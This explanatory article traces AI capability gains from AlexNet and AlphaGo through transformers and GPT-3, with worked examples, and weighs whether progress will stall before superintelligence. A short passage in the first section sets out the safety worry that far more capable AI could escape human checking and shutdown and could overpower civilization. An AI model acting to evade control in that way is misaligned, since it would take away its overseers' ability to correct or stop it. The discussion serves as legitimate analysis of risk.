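# Jumps in AI capability from 2012 to 2024, and whether progress will stall before superintelligence

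## What would it mean for AI progress to stall before superintelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or proving a theorem. The field dates from the 1950s, and for decades its results fell short of what researchers had promised. Progress sped up from 2012. Programs learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs, then beat the best players of the board game Go, then wrote fluent text, and by 2024 they were solving hard problems in mathematics. These advances often came soon after experts had identified an obstacle to them. Some writers infer that the remaining obstacles will also be overcome, and that AI will far surpass human ability. Others expect progress to level off first.

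The AI systems of late 2026 are far more advanced than the chatbots of 2024. *AI #197*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, identifies OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in early December, and describes it as intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. Two weeks earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He had worked out the proof with the company's Claude model, and two organisations that check proofs by computer certified it within a day, as IBTimes Australia reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

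### How a neural network learns

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph or a code for each piece of a text. It multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and the resulting numbers represent an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters. They start out more or less random, and a process of correction called training moves them to useful values.

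A network with a single parameter, w, can illustrate how training works. Suppose the network computes output = w × input, and one training example has an input of 2 and a right answer of 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. The training program squares this gap to measure the error, then calculates the slope, which is how fast the error changes as w changes. Here the slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger w would reduce the error, so the program increases w by a small fraction of 16. With a fraction of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the gap shrinks to 2.4. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the gap to 1.44. After a few dozen steps, w is very close to 3, a value no programmer specified.

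Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn in the same way but on a much larger scale, with billions or even trillions of parameters. Their examples come from written text. The network predicts the next piece of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts every parameter slightly. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total is the model's training compute, the usual measure of how much effort went into a model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, estimates that training compute for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade.

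Researchers use benchmarks to measure how much all this computing has improved AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that lets people compare many models. The tasks might be a few hundred mathematics problems, or bugs in real software for the model to fix.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches capable humans at nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Definitions of both terms vary in how much they require. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an Indian Express explainer, describes AGI as the level at which machines outperform humans on most tasks. Genewein and colleagues require only the performance of a median human on most cognitive tasks. They point out that the first such system will already be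 superhuman at many of these tasks, because current models are.

The same researchers define a superintelligence as a system that beats large groups of human experts in virtually every field. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. An AI as good as a human expert at everything, but no better, would fall between their two definitions.

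Safety researchers worry about AI beyond human level because it would be harder to control. People can hope to check the work of a system about as capable as they are, and to stop it if they must, but they might be unable to do either with a far more capable one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, fears a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and produces systems that could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her among several alarmed people, and adds that this is a small community whose premises others hotly contest. If progress stalled first, such systems would never arrive, or would arrive years later, leaving more time for safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in September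 2026 to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The world would keep changing after a stall. Under DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence, progress could stop before reaching it and still leave an AI with expert skill in every subject, which its owners could copy as often as their computers allowed. Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient methods cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. If costs kept falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if the best model never improved.

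### Four meanings of "wall"

People who say AI will hit a wall may mean any of four things, and they often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

The most modest claim is that one method stops producing better models, usually the method of making language models bigger and training them on more text. To establish this, one would want a series of models built the same way, each with several times the compute of the one before, that score about the same on tests where higher scores are still possible.

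AI progress has stalled, or reached a plateau, when the best system anyone can build, by any method, is scarcely better than the best of several years earlier. Claiming that the field has stalled goes much further than claiming that one method has stopped improving. A stall could happen because researchers ran out of ideas, chips, electricity, data or money. The evidence for it would have to cover every serious approach, including new ones.

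Go shows that one method can stall while the field keeps progressing. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. The same approach failed at Go, which has many more possible moves than chess. Anyone who said in 2000 that chess-style search would not produce a Go champion was right about the method. But in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by combining search with deep neural networks trained on thousands of human games. The web essay *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses this case alongside similar ones from image recognition and language, and concludes that researchers will probably get past whatever obstacles are left. The essay acknowledges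 that nobody knows how long that would take. The two victories were nineteen years apart, which is long enough to matter to anyone planning around a date.

Other people mean that AI would hit a ceiling, because something about intelligence, or about machines that learn from human examples, keeps capability near the human level whatever the method. AI would stall on reaching such a ceiling, but a stall would not prove that the ceiling exists, since a new idea might end the stall ten years later. Stronger evidence would be if quite different methods, given ever more compute, all leveled off at about the same point, close to the best humans, in many subjects. AlphaGo does not refute the claim, because it is superhuman only at Go and the claim is about general ability. Genewein and colleagues think such a ceiling is unlikely, at least for large groups of AIs working together.

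Lastly, people may halt the work by law, treaty or agreement among companies. The curve of capability could look the same as in a stall, but companies would be cancelling training runs that they had the chips and money to carry out, and progress would presumably pick up again if the ban ended. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. A person can consistently hope for a halt because they believe no technical wall exists. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* predicts that researchers will keep going "unless and until humanity steps in".

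### Stall, slowdown and saturation

A flat line on a chart of benchmark scores often means only that the test has become too easy to measure further progress. Such charts are the most common evidence in arguments that AI has hit a wall. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 questions and that the best model of each year gets 20, 60, 95, 97 and 97 of them right. Nobody can tell from the last three scores whether the later models are better. Most benchmarks have the wrong answer listed for a few questions, so 97 may be the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, and they need a harder test to compare the models. If this year's model scores 70 on the new test and the model from three years ago scores 10, the field was improving all along. If they score 12 and 10, it probably was not.

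METR has had to deal with this problem in its own work. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. In November 2026 METR added tasks far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who made the update, also describe those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

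Another way to avoid saturation is to combine many benchmarks, so that harder tests can still distinguish between models that get top scores on easier ones. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's performance is somewhat uneven across subjects, since it scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

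We can use an index of this kind to distinguish a slowdown from a stall. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam mentions a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, meaning the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. If that rule held, three more years at 14 points a year would make the tasks within reach about 340 times longer. Three years at seven points a year would make them about 18 times longer. That would be a severe slowdown for any company that had planned on the old trend, but AI would still be changing quickly. At one point a year, the tasks would become only 50% longer in three years, which would be a stall. The threshold is partly a matter of judgment, but two points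 a year or less for at least three years, on tests where higher scores are still possible, seems fair.

AI progress in late 2026 is nowhere near a stall. OpenAI's reading of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate is hard to evaluate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A summary on a little-known site, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across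 alternative analyses, and 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The size of the acceleration is therefore in doubt, but even the lowest of these figures would mean that progress sped up.

Whether AI progress appears to have stalled can also depend on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone would support the view that there was one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That view fails only when unreleased models are included. Similarly, a company that kept its best systems to itself could make progress appear to have plateaued.

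There is also strong evidence that benchmark charts overstate what AI can do in an office. From figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI, Naam calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. This gap is not evidence of a stall, because a stall concerns the rate of gain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents (AI systems that carry out a job step by step on their own) completed at the company rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, although staff may have changed the mix of tasks they handed over. Naam also argues that the length of task in real use grew much more slowly from June to October than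 forecasters had projected. If that holds up, growth in real use fell short of the forecasts.

Progress might also stop in one kind of work and continue in others. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which takes judgement and has no answer key, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models kept improving at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. A stall confined to judgement would keep AI short of superintelligence, which requires outperforming humans at nearly every mental task. An index based mostly on automatically scored tests might not show such a stall for years.

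## What changed between 2012 and 2017, from image recognition to Go?

Between 2012 and 2017, neural networks went from a minority interest to the standard method for recognising images, translating text and playing Go. Before 2012, many researchers had concluded that networks with many layers were too hard to train.

### AlexNet and the recognition of photographs

Before 2012, programs that named the object in a photograph usually relied on features that engineers designed by hand, such as the direction of the edges in each part of the picture. A fairly simple learning program then used these features to sort photographs into categories. Most vision researchers thought engineers had to design the features by hand.

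In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes the network and its results. The contest's main measure is the top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the right label is not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The 15.3% comes from averaging the guesses of seven networks, two of which had extra training on a larger set of images. One network alone got 18.2%, still far below the runner-up's error, which also came from averaging several programs.

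AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means that it detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels. The program slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the colour values underneath and adds up the results. For example, take a simpler 3-by-3 filter with −1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and 1s on the right. Over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, the sum is 3. Over a patch of even brightness, the sum is 0, so this filter picks out vertical edges. AlexNet's weights are set by training, after which many of the first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles and others to blobs of colour.

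The next layer applies its own filters to the first layer's results, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those. AlexNet has five layers of this kind, followed by three ordinary layers, the last of which gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Sliding the same filters over the whole picture also reduces the number of weights. The 96 filters in the first layer have about 35,000 weights in total, while a layer of the same size with a separate weight for every connection would have needed about 44 billion.

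The network still required a lot of arithmetic, but the sums at one position do not depend on the sums at another, so a chip can do many of them at once. Graphics chips, designed for video games, work this way. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote fast convolution code for them and trained the network on two gaming cards. The network went through the training photographs about 90 times in five to six days.

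Those photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million images that people recruited online had labelled by hand. The contest used 1.2 million of them for training, where most earlier collections had tens of thousands. Even so, a network with 60 million parameters could have memorised much of the training set without learning to recognise new images. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on random crops and mirror images of each photograph. They also used dropout, a recent technique that randomly switches off half the neurons in a layer for each example, so that no neuron can rely on particular others.

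Dropout was new, but much of the design was decades old. Convolutional networks date from around 1980. Backpropagation, the method for working out how to correct the weights in many layers at once, caused great excitement in the 1980s but then fell short of its advocates' hopes. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that this happened because deep networks "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation" than anyone had at the time. They credit Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, who built ImageNet, with supplying the essential data that had been missing.

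*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* treats AlexNet as an example of an architectural insight that allowed the field to advance, but AlexNet's inventors said the main obstacle was a shortage of data and computing power. The difference affects what we can learn from AlexNet about later obstacles, because people can see such a shortage easing year by year but can't predict when someone will have a new idea.

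### Learning Atari games from the screen

A program learning to play a video game gets only a score, whereas ImageNet supplied the right answer for every photograph. The points may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned them. Learning from such rewards is called reinforcement learning. One famous early success was TD-Gammon, which taught itself backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself and became as good as the best humans. Similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. Others showed that combining reinforcement learning with neural networks could make the learning unstable.

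In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) again combined reinforcement learning with a neural network, this time a convolutional one. They all worked at DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought the following year. Their program, the deep Q-network or DQN, played games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. It had no access to the rules or the positions of objects, only to the last four frames of the screen, shrunk and converted to greyscale. Its output was one number, Q, for each possible joystick action. Q is an estimate of how many points the player will collect after taking that action, with later points counting for somewhat less.

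The program learned Q by comparing its estimates with what happened next. Suppose it estimates that moving left is worth 4. It moves left and scores 1 point, and on the new screen its best action has an estimated value of 5. If points one step later count for 90% as much, moving left was worth about 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The training program adjusts the network's parameters so that its estimate rises from 4 towards 5.5. Over many repetitions, the value of a reward spreads back to the actions that led to it. At first DQN acted entirely at random. Later it usually took the action with the highest Q, but it still tried a random action occasionally, since otherwise it might have missed better ones.

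Successive frames of a game look almost alike, and a network that trains on them in order tends to adapt to whatever it is doing at the moment and forget the rest. Mnih and colleagues used a 1993 technique called experience replay, storing the last million steps and training on random samples from them. This smoothed the learning, and the network's estimates never diverged in their experiments.

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on seven games with the same design and almost the same settings. It beat an expert human player at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, averaging 168 points at Breakout against the human's 31. At Beam Rider it scored a little over half as much as the human. At Space Invaders, Q\*bert and Seaquest it reached 16%, 10% and 6% of the human score. The researchers thought these last three games were harder because they require a long-term strategy.

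DeepMind's larger study, published in *Nature* in 2015, covered 49 games. DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on more than half of them, but it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, the player has to climb ladders, cross a room and get past a rolling skull to fetch a key before earning any points. Random joystick movements almost never get that far, so the program has no reward to learn from. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, tried to address this by starting the program from points that human players had reached, and its scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye improved substantially. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), researchers did not report success across a standard set of 57 Atari games until 2020, seven years after the first DQN paper.

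### Neural machine translation

Until the mid-2010s, the main translation programs stored large tables of phrases with their likely translations and pieced sentences together from them. In 2014 Sutskever, by then at Google, worked with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le on a replacement made entirely of neural networks. One network read a sentence word by word and turned it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another wrote the translation from that list. It slightly outscored a phrase-based system on a standard English-to-French test. But a fixed-length list holds a long sentence poorly. The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced a mechanism now called attention, which let the writing network look back over the original sentence and give more weight to the words that mattered for the next word of the translation. Google began moving its Translate service to neural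 networks in late 2016, and reported that the networks cut errors by about 60% on average when people compared translations of isolated, simple sentences. The networks learned from the enormous stock of texts that people had already translated.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves. Searching every line of play is impossible in either game. Chess programs look some moves ahead and then judge the position with a formula based on factors such as the value of the remaining pieces. Nobody had written a good formula for Go, where all the stones are alike and a group that looks safe may turn out to be lost much later. The best Go programs instead played out the rest of the game thousands of times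 with quick, partly random moves and counted how often each side won. They played as well as a strong amateur.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) used convolutional networks to reduce the search in two ways. A policy network suggests moves worth considering, which narrows the search. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop early.

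The researchers first trained the policy network to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it was right 57.0% of the time, while the best result from other groups was 44.4%. They then made a copy and had it play against earlier versions of itself, changing its parameters to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of games against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 games before every move.

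When the team trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but have the same winner. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. Trained on these positions, the value network had an error of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data, close enough to show that it was no longer just memorising.

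AlphaGo combined the two networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time and keeps a record of how each move has fared. A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how it chose. Suppose that Black is deciding between moves A and B, and that the policy network gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3. Each move has a running score:

score = average result so far + probability ÷ (1 + number of times tried)

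At the start A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3, so the program tries A. It judges the resulting position in two ways, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The value network gives 0.1, which is slightly good for Black. A much faster and cruder program also plays the game to its end, and Black loses, for a score of −1. The average is −0.45. A's score drops to −0.45 + 0.5 ÷ 2 = −0.2, so the program tries B next.

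After B, the value network gives 0.2 and Black wins the quick game, for an average of 0.6. B's score becomes 0.6 + 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.75. The next simulation goes through B again and one move further, to a strong reply by White, where the judgement is only 0.2. B's average result falls to 0.4 and its score to 0.5. The program repeats this many times, searching deeper along the lines with good results, and finally plays the move it has tried most often. That may well be B, although the policy network rated A higher.

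The original network, trained to imitate human players, was better for suggesting moves than the copy that could beat it. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrates on a single best one. The copy was still useful for training the value network, which evaluated positions better when it learned from the copy's games.

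In a tournament against other Go programs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. In October 2015 it played a formal match against Fan Hui, the European champion, and won all five games. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a head start, and Silver and colleagues report that people had thought this was at least a decade away. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, but the version that played Fan still used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips.

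Fan was a good professional, but well below the best in the world. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1 in March 2016, most of a decade earlier than some experts had predicted. In 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. A University of Alberta course timeline lists both results.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

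AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human games. David Silver and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) that they wanted to do without human data because, for some problems, human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. AlphaGo Zero knew only the rules and began by playing at random. *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (Axios, 2017) reported that after three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) identifies the loser as the version that had defeated a champion.

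The program improves because a search chooses better moves than the network alone. Suppose the network again gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.3, but the search ends up spending 30% of its attempts on A and 60% on B. The training program adjusts the network towards those new proportions. It also waits for the game to finish and moves the network's estimate of the winner towards the real result. The next search starts from better suggestions and better judgements, so it finds better moves still, and the network learns from those. One network does both jobs. In the formula that the researchers minimise,

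l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

z is the result of the game and v the network's estimate of it, **π** holds the search's proportions and **p** the network's probabilities, and the last term discourages very large parameters (θ).

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the features specific to Go from AlphaGo Zero and called the result AlphaZero. They trained it separately for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with nearly identical settings. Each trained network then played 100 games against a leading program.

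| Game | Full training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

The chess result surprised specialists. Programmers had refined engines like Stockfish for decades, and most believed that AlphaZero's kind of search was worse for chess. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but it was more selective. During training, it discovered the most popular human openings by itself, and it overtook Stockfish after four hours.

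AlphaZero's training times were short because it generated its practice games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. A single chip would have needed about 19 years to play the 21 million games of Go. Silver and colleagues point out that the version of AlphaGo Zero it played, shown in the table, had trained for far less time than DeepMind's final version. Some chess programmers complained that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute for every move, which kept it from using its skill at managing time. In a 1,000-game rematch against Stockfish that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

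### What the advances had in common, and where they stopped

These systems relied heavily on old ideas. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist quoted by Axios, treated AlphaGo Zero's success as a vindication of reinforcement learning, which had existed for decades. But the amount of computing power was new. AlexNet trained on two gaming cards in 2012, and five years later AlphaZero used thousands of specialised chips.

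All the systems also had a training signal that a computer could read without help. For AlexNet it was a label, for DQN a score, for the translation systems an existing translation, and for AlphaGo a win or a loss. When the signal was rare, as in Montezuma's Revenge, DQN failed, even though the game is simple enough for a child to play.

Methods carried over from one problem to another much better than skills did. DQN and AlphaGo both used convolutional networks, the kind that had succeeded with photographs. *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* credits AlphaZero with finally letting AI play several games well using one algorithm. That is fair for board games, although DQN had used one algorithm for seven video games in 2013. But a network that AlphaZero had trained for chess could not play shogi. To learn shogi, AlphaZero had to start again from random moves with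 a new set of parameters.

AlphaZero also needed perfect knowledge of the rules. It used them to work out the exact board position after each move and to determine who had won. A doctor choosing a treatment has no exact simulator of the patient, and cannot try the treatment a million times on the same person. Board games are unusual in allowing unlimited practice at almost no risk, so success at them is weak evidence that the same method will work in medicine or business.

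The time it took to get past an obstacle also varied widely. Backpropagation needed more data and computing power, which took about 25 years to arrive. Extending self-play from backgammon to Go took about as long, but AlphaGo went from beating a European champion to beating Lee in five months. Conversation was still out of reach in 2017. It has no final score, so a program couldn't practise it by playing both sides and counting the wins.

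## What changed between 2017 and 2024, from the transformer to reasoning models?

Conversation has no final score to train on, but ordinary text provides a different training signal, because each prediction of the next word can be checked against the actual word. The text needs no labelling, and billions of pages are available for training. Researchers had built small networks that predicted the next word since the early 2000s, but in 2017 the best ones were slow to train because they processed text one word at a time. A faster design and a huge increase in size led to chatbots within five years, and by 2024 to programs that did well in mathematics contests for the strongest school students.

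### The transformer

The translation networks of 2016 were mostly recurrent. After each word, a recurrent network updates a list of numbers that represents the sentence so far. It can't start on the next word until it has finished that update, so much of a graphics chip sits idle. Recurrent networks also have trouble relating words that are far apart. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to go through every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine which kind of bank this is, and the more steps a decision takes, the harder it is to learn.

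*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network built around attention, without recurrence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had added attention to a recurrent network in 2014. Jakob Uszkoreit was one of the eight researchers, nearly all at Google, who designed the transformer.

A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, from which it calculates three more lists: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one word's query with another word's key shows how relevant the second word is to the first, and the values carry the information that passes between them. In an example with invented numbers for three words of Uszkoreit's sentence, "bank" has the query (1, 3), and the keys are (3, −1) for "arrived", (1, 0) for "bank" itself and (0, 1) for "river". The network multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds the results, so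 "river" scores 1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3, while "bank" scores 1 and "arrived" scores 0.

The network then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises the number e, about 2.72, to the power of each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their total of 23.8. "River" gets a weight of about 0.84, "bank" 0.11 and "arrived" 0.04. The new representation of "bank" is the average of the three values with these weights. If one number in each value stands for a connection with water, and it is 1 for "river", 0.5 for "bank" and 0 for "arrived", the new number for "bank" is about 0.9. This moves the representation of "bank" closer to a riverbank than to a place that lends money. Uszkoreit reports that the group's English-to-French model linked the two words in this way.

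For a whole sentence at once, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V are tables with one row for each word's query, key and value, softmax is the step that turns scores into weights, and dₖ is how many numbers a key has. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from getting too large. Without it, Vaswani and colleagues suspect, the slope that guides training would become extremely small. The standard transformer does eight of these calculations side by side in each layer, so that a word can draw on several others for different reasons. It also adds numbers that mark each word's position, because the formula alone takes no account of word order.

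These sums for "bank" don't depend on the sums for "arrived", so a chip can process all the words of a sentence together. The drawback is that each word must be compared with every word in the sentence. Ten words need 100 comparisons and 1,000 words need a million, but for sentences of normal length the gain in speed outweighed the extra work. On a standard English-to-German test, the large transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely the wording matches human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, from several networks combined, and the transformer needed less than a third of their training compute. It trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

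The transformer came from a change of design, whereas AlexNet had mainly needed more data and computing power. But much of the transformer's later importance came from letting researchers use far more computing power.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019 OpenAI trained a transformer called GPT-2 to predict the next word of web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, over ten times as many as the company's first GPT. Radford, Wu and colleagues describe the training data in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They collected about eight million documents from links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and other users had rated well.

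The researchers hoped that a large enough network would learn useful tasks while learning to predict web pages. For example, an English article may quote a French politician and then translate the quote, and a network that has learned some French will predict the translation better. Radford and colleagues therefore tested GPT-2 on tasks without any further training. It answered questions about a passage as well as three out of four comparison systems, all of which had learned from more than 127,000 examples. On another test, which asks for the last word of a passage that makes sense only in context, earlier language models had got 19% right. GPT-2 got 53%, or 63% once the researchers filtered out words that are unlikely to end a sentence. The higher score was only 4 points above the previous record, set by a system that could choose only words already in the passage. Of the four versions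 of GPT-2, the larger ones did better, and even the largest was still improving when training stopped.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited worries about malicious use as the reason for at first releasing only a much smaller version of GPT-2. OpenAI published the full model that November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019). GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, but it was poor at recalling facts. It correctly answered only 4% of a set of real questions that people had typed into Google.

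GPT-3 followed in 2020, with the same basic design and 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It trained on 300 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model of this size could pick up a task from a few examples, as people do. At the time, good results on a new task usually required fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead left the parameters unchanged and gave GPT-3 a text with a few dozen examples, followed by an unfinished one for it to complete. When the task was to recover words with stray punctuation between their letters, GPT-3 got 8% right with only an instruction, 45% after one example and 67% after 100. Text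 like this is rare on the web, so the model was probably picking up the task from the examples.

They tested arithmetic in the same way, with 2,000 random problems of each type. An answer counted only if every digit was right.

| Digits in each number | Addition, % correct | Subtraction, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 98.9 |
| 3 | 80.2 | 94.2 |
| 4 | 25–26 | 25–26 |
| 5 | 9–10 | 9–10 |

GPT-3 got these results in 2020, with examples in the prompt. The next largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and all the other problems less than 10% of the time.

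GPT-3 seems to have learned part of the method for addition and relied on familiar numbers for the rest. A program that had learned the whole method would not collapse like this when the numbers got longer. But there is some evidence that GPT-3 did more than memorise answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the subtractions, though they searched for only two ways of writing each problem. Many wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating rather than remembering. Later researchers found that language models do better with numbers that appear often in their training text. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey that covers this work, also attributes the errors to the way models split text into tokens, which may break a long number at unpredictable points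 and make its digits hard to line up.

GPT-3 was more impressive at writing. When about 80 people judged whether short news stories were written by a person or by GPT-3, they were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 86% for a deliberately bad model. Language models of this period still solved less than 10% of competition mathematics problems, even after fine-tuning. One wrong step ruins a proof, whereas readers may not notice a wrong sentence in a fluent news story.

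### AlphaFold 2

Attention also proved useful in biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take years. By 2020 biologists knew the shapes of about 100,000 proteins and the amino-acid sequences of billions. They had spent 50 years looking for a way to calculate a protein's shape from its sequence.

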